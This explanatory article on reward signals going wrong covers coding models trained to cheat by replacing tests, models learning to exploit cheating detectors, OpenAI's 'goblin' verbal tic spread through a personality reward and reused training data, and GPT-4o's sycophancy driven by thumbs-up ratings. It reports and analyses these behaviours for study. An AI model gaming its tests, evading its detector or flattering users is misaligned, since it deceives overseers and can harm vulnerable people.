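The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged exploit earned no more than an honest failure. Leaving out flagged solutions worked slightly less well because the detector didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the tests. Those solutions still earned the reward, so replacing the tests became more common, and outright cheating rose slowly with it. A penalty counteracts this by making every part of a flagged solution less likely, including the test replacement.

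Penalties also do more damage when the detector is wrong, because a false alarm cancels the reward for an honest solution. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented more cheating than leaving solutions out did, but the model learned less about programming. The detector that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet it did better than the one with 90% accuracy. The team had made the 90% detector by flipping correct labels, while the one that read internal activity may have picked up early signs of cheating. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the detector instead.

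A third remedy, inoculation prompting, uses a training prompt that presents cheating on the tests as acceptable. The developer removes the prompt after training. A model that cheats with permission should be less likely to learn to cheat in general. In the programming experiment, this gave only modest protection, results varied widely between runs, and the model lost some programming ability. It worked better in Anthropic's study, which used it to keep the exploit from leading to other bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy, citing later work in which models still generalised badly.

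None of these remedies directly addresses reward-seeking. A penalty may teach a model that cheating is wrong, or only that this grader detects it, and the model would behave the same way during training in either case. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking at several points during training instead of waiting until the model is in use.

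## Two reward signals that went wrong in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and style. One of them led the chatbot to bring up goblins, and another, based on users' ratings, helped make it sycophantic. Most public information about both rewards comes from OpenAI, although reporters have also interviewed its staff about the second.

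### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurrent expressions that have little to do with what the context needs. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. The company did not find the increase especially alarming.

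After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the creatures became even more common. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

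Instructions like these would produce some whimsy without any special training. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not say how large the difference was, but even a slight advantage adds up over thousands of prompts.

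OpenAI also doesn't disclose what kind of scorer this was. A hand-written formula seems unlikely, because playfulness is hard to count. A reward model trained on human choices would fit the description, and so would a grader with written instructions. The comparison doesn't establish that the scorer rewarded the word "goblin" itself. Replies with goblins in them may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout. A goblin metaphor can go with almost any subject, like the wedding parties in the sentiment experiment.

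The reward probably amplified an existing habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would be well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started earlier. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so the first goblins must have had another source, which OpenAI has not identified.

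### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The absolute numbers would still have been very different. If mentions rose from 78 to 156 per 10,000 replies with the instructions, the same proportional rise without them would be from 1 to 2. One would expect proportional growth if training raised the log probability of "goblin" by a similar amount under every prompt, which is plausible because the same parameters always produce the word.

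That is transfer within a single model. OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next:

1. The Nerdy reward gives high scores to playful replies, some of which mention goblins.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such replies more common.
3. Developers collect some of the model's outputs as examples for imitation training.
4. The next model learns from those examples that goblins belong in a good answer.
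5. It writes about goblins more readily, so its outputs can pass the habit on again.

A search of GPT-5.5's imitation data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Reused data would explain this. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no comparison of models trained with and without the affected examples, which would be needed to separate the effect of the data from that of the reward.

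The instructions attached to the reused examples may have strongly affected how far the goblin habit spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models to imitate replies that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) for each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which resembles Nerdy, the habit spread much less, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others.

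Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training changes this shared character when the prompt is close to the default, but mostly changes the role specific to that prompt when it is more distant. Earlier training can weaken this distinction. When a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the effects of later sycophancy training under other prompts spread more widely, and the average gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

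These experiments mostly used imitation, so they are indirect evidence about the effect of the Nerdy reward and more direct evidence about the effect of reusing data. If OpenAI's examples mentioned goblins but contained no Nerdy instructions, the next model would have learned to mention goblins by default.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex. OpenAI therefore added an instruction never to mention certain creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction appeared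 twice in Codex's public code, where people found it before OpenAI had explained it.

An instruction can suppress a verbal habit without removing the tendency behind it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. Filtering the training data acts on the tendency itself, but a word-based filter can discard a sensible answer about pigeons and keep a whimsical metaphor about an animal that isn't on its list.

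Zhao and colleagues tried to keep a habit of mentioning goblins from spreading beyond the prompt used to train it. During training, they added a KL penalty that compares the model with its starting version under the default prompt. In the Llama model, this cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%. Such a penalty could limit transfer from a Nerdy reward. It would not help once the examples for default behaviour included goblins, because the starting model would already have the habit.

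Reused outputs can also end up in the comparisons that train a reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour or penalise the recognisable style of particular language models. On average, style accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but the figure reached 4% to 16% for some models. A developer who cleans the imitation data may also need to check the preference data.

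### Thumbs-up as a reward

A year before the goblin post, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

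Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), revealed that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

This signal came from people rating one reply at a time rather than comparing several. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up has not seen the franker reply they might have received instead. Comparisons also hold the request fixed, whereas clicks depend on who chooses to rate a reply, when in the conversation they do it, and what the conversation is about. A model trained to predict clicks can therefore do well partly by recognising cheerful conversations. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned the clicks into scores.

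The update combined the reward from clicks with other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the model's information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that look harmless separately can combine badly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.7 higher. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 30%, the frank reply leads by 0.42 − 0.21, or 0.21. Now suppose another change narrows the primary reward's gap to 0.25. Without the thumbs reward, the frank reply still leads. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.035, and training reinforces flattery.

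Meta ran a similar experiment and published much more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Users did so for about one reply in a thousand. The classifier seemed an excellent proxy, since its average score across ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The team then used it as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users.

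| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the classifier had learned to score farewells highly. The model trained with the heaviest weight on the classifier's score repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The high correlation had been measured on models that were not trained on the classifier, and it did not predict the over-optimisation that occurred once training began.

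*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The team concluded that models of user feedback were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and used them only as extra scores when choosing among sampled replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

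### The release and the rollback

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good offline and A/B results, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied heavily on users' immediate approval.

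Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. Staff called the update "HH". It won the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it validated people too readily. Three employees said this team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem.

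OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain the March version's sycophancy. Ordinary preference training may have caused it, since Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which replies that matched a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings.

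The stakes were higher than with the goblins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The cases were not confined to the few days when the April update was in use, so they can't be attributed to the thumbs reward.

### Detection and auditing

The goblin mentions were easy to overlook because one goblin in one answer does no harm. OpenAI first measured them in November 2025 and did not trace the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4 the following March. The flattery drew complaints almost at once, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Flattery is harder to measure than goblin mentions, which are easy to count. Wu and colleagues point out that counting phrases can reveal a tic, but detecting sycophancy requires judging whether the model's praise or agreement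 was warranted.

The company could have checked for both faults before training. For example, it could have run its goblin comparison on outputs from the starting model, then edited pairs of replies so that they differed only in that word. If a reply scores higher with "a little goblin in your code" than with "a little bug in your code", the scorer is biased towards the word "goblin". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such pairs to test for biases such as a preference for padding, and found that the preference model disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases.

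But that kind of test requires someone to suspect goblins first. Two other methods need less guesswork. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token reply to a prompt. This can expose favoured words, but not a word that scores well only inside a metaphor. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, probably too few to include any mention of goblins. It identified six habits that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

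A search for rare words needs far more text. A developer could sample many replies to each of thousands of prompts, then rank every word by how much higher replies containing it score than other replies to the same prompt. With 50,000 words, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 2,500 by chance, so the top candidates would need retesting on new prompts. "Goblin" would probably have passed the retest, provided the starting model used it often enough to measure.

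User feedback labels can show a problem before training begins. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. OpenAI could have made a similar count for praise, or added undeserved compliments to replies and checked whether the thumbs reward rose. It would also have had to test the rewards together, at the weights used in training. In the example with invented numbers, the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.7 higher throughout, and only the weighted total shows when that reply starts to score higher overall.
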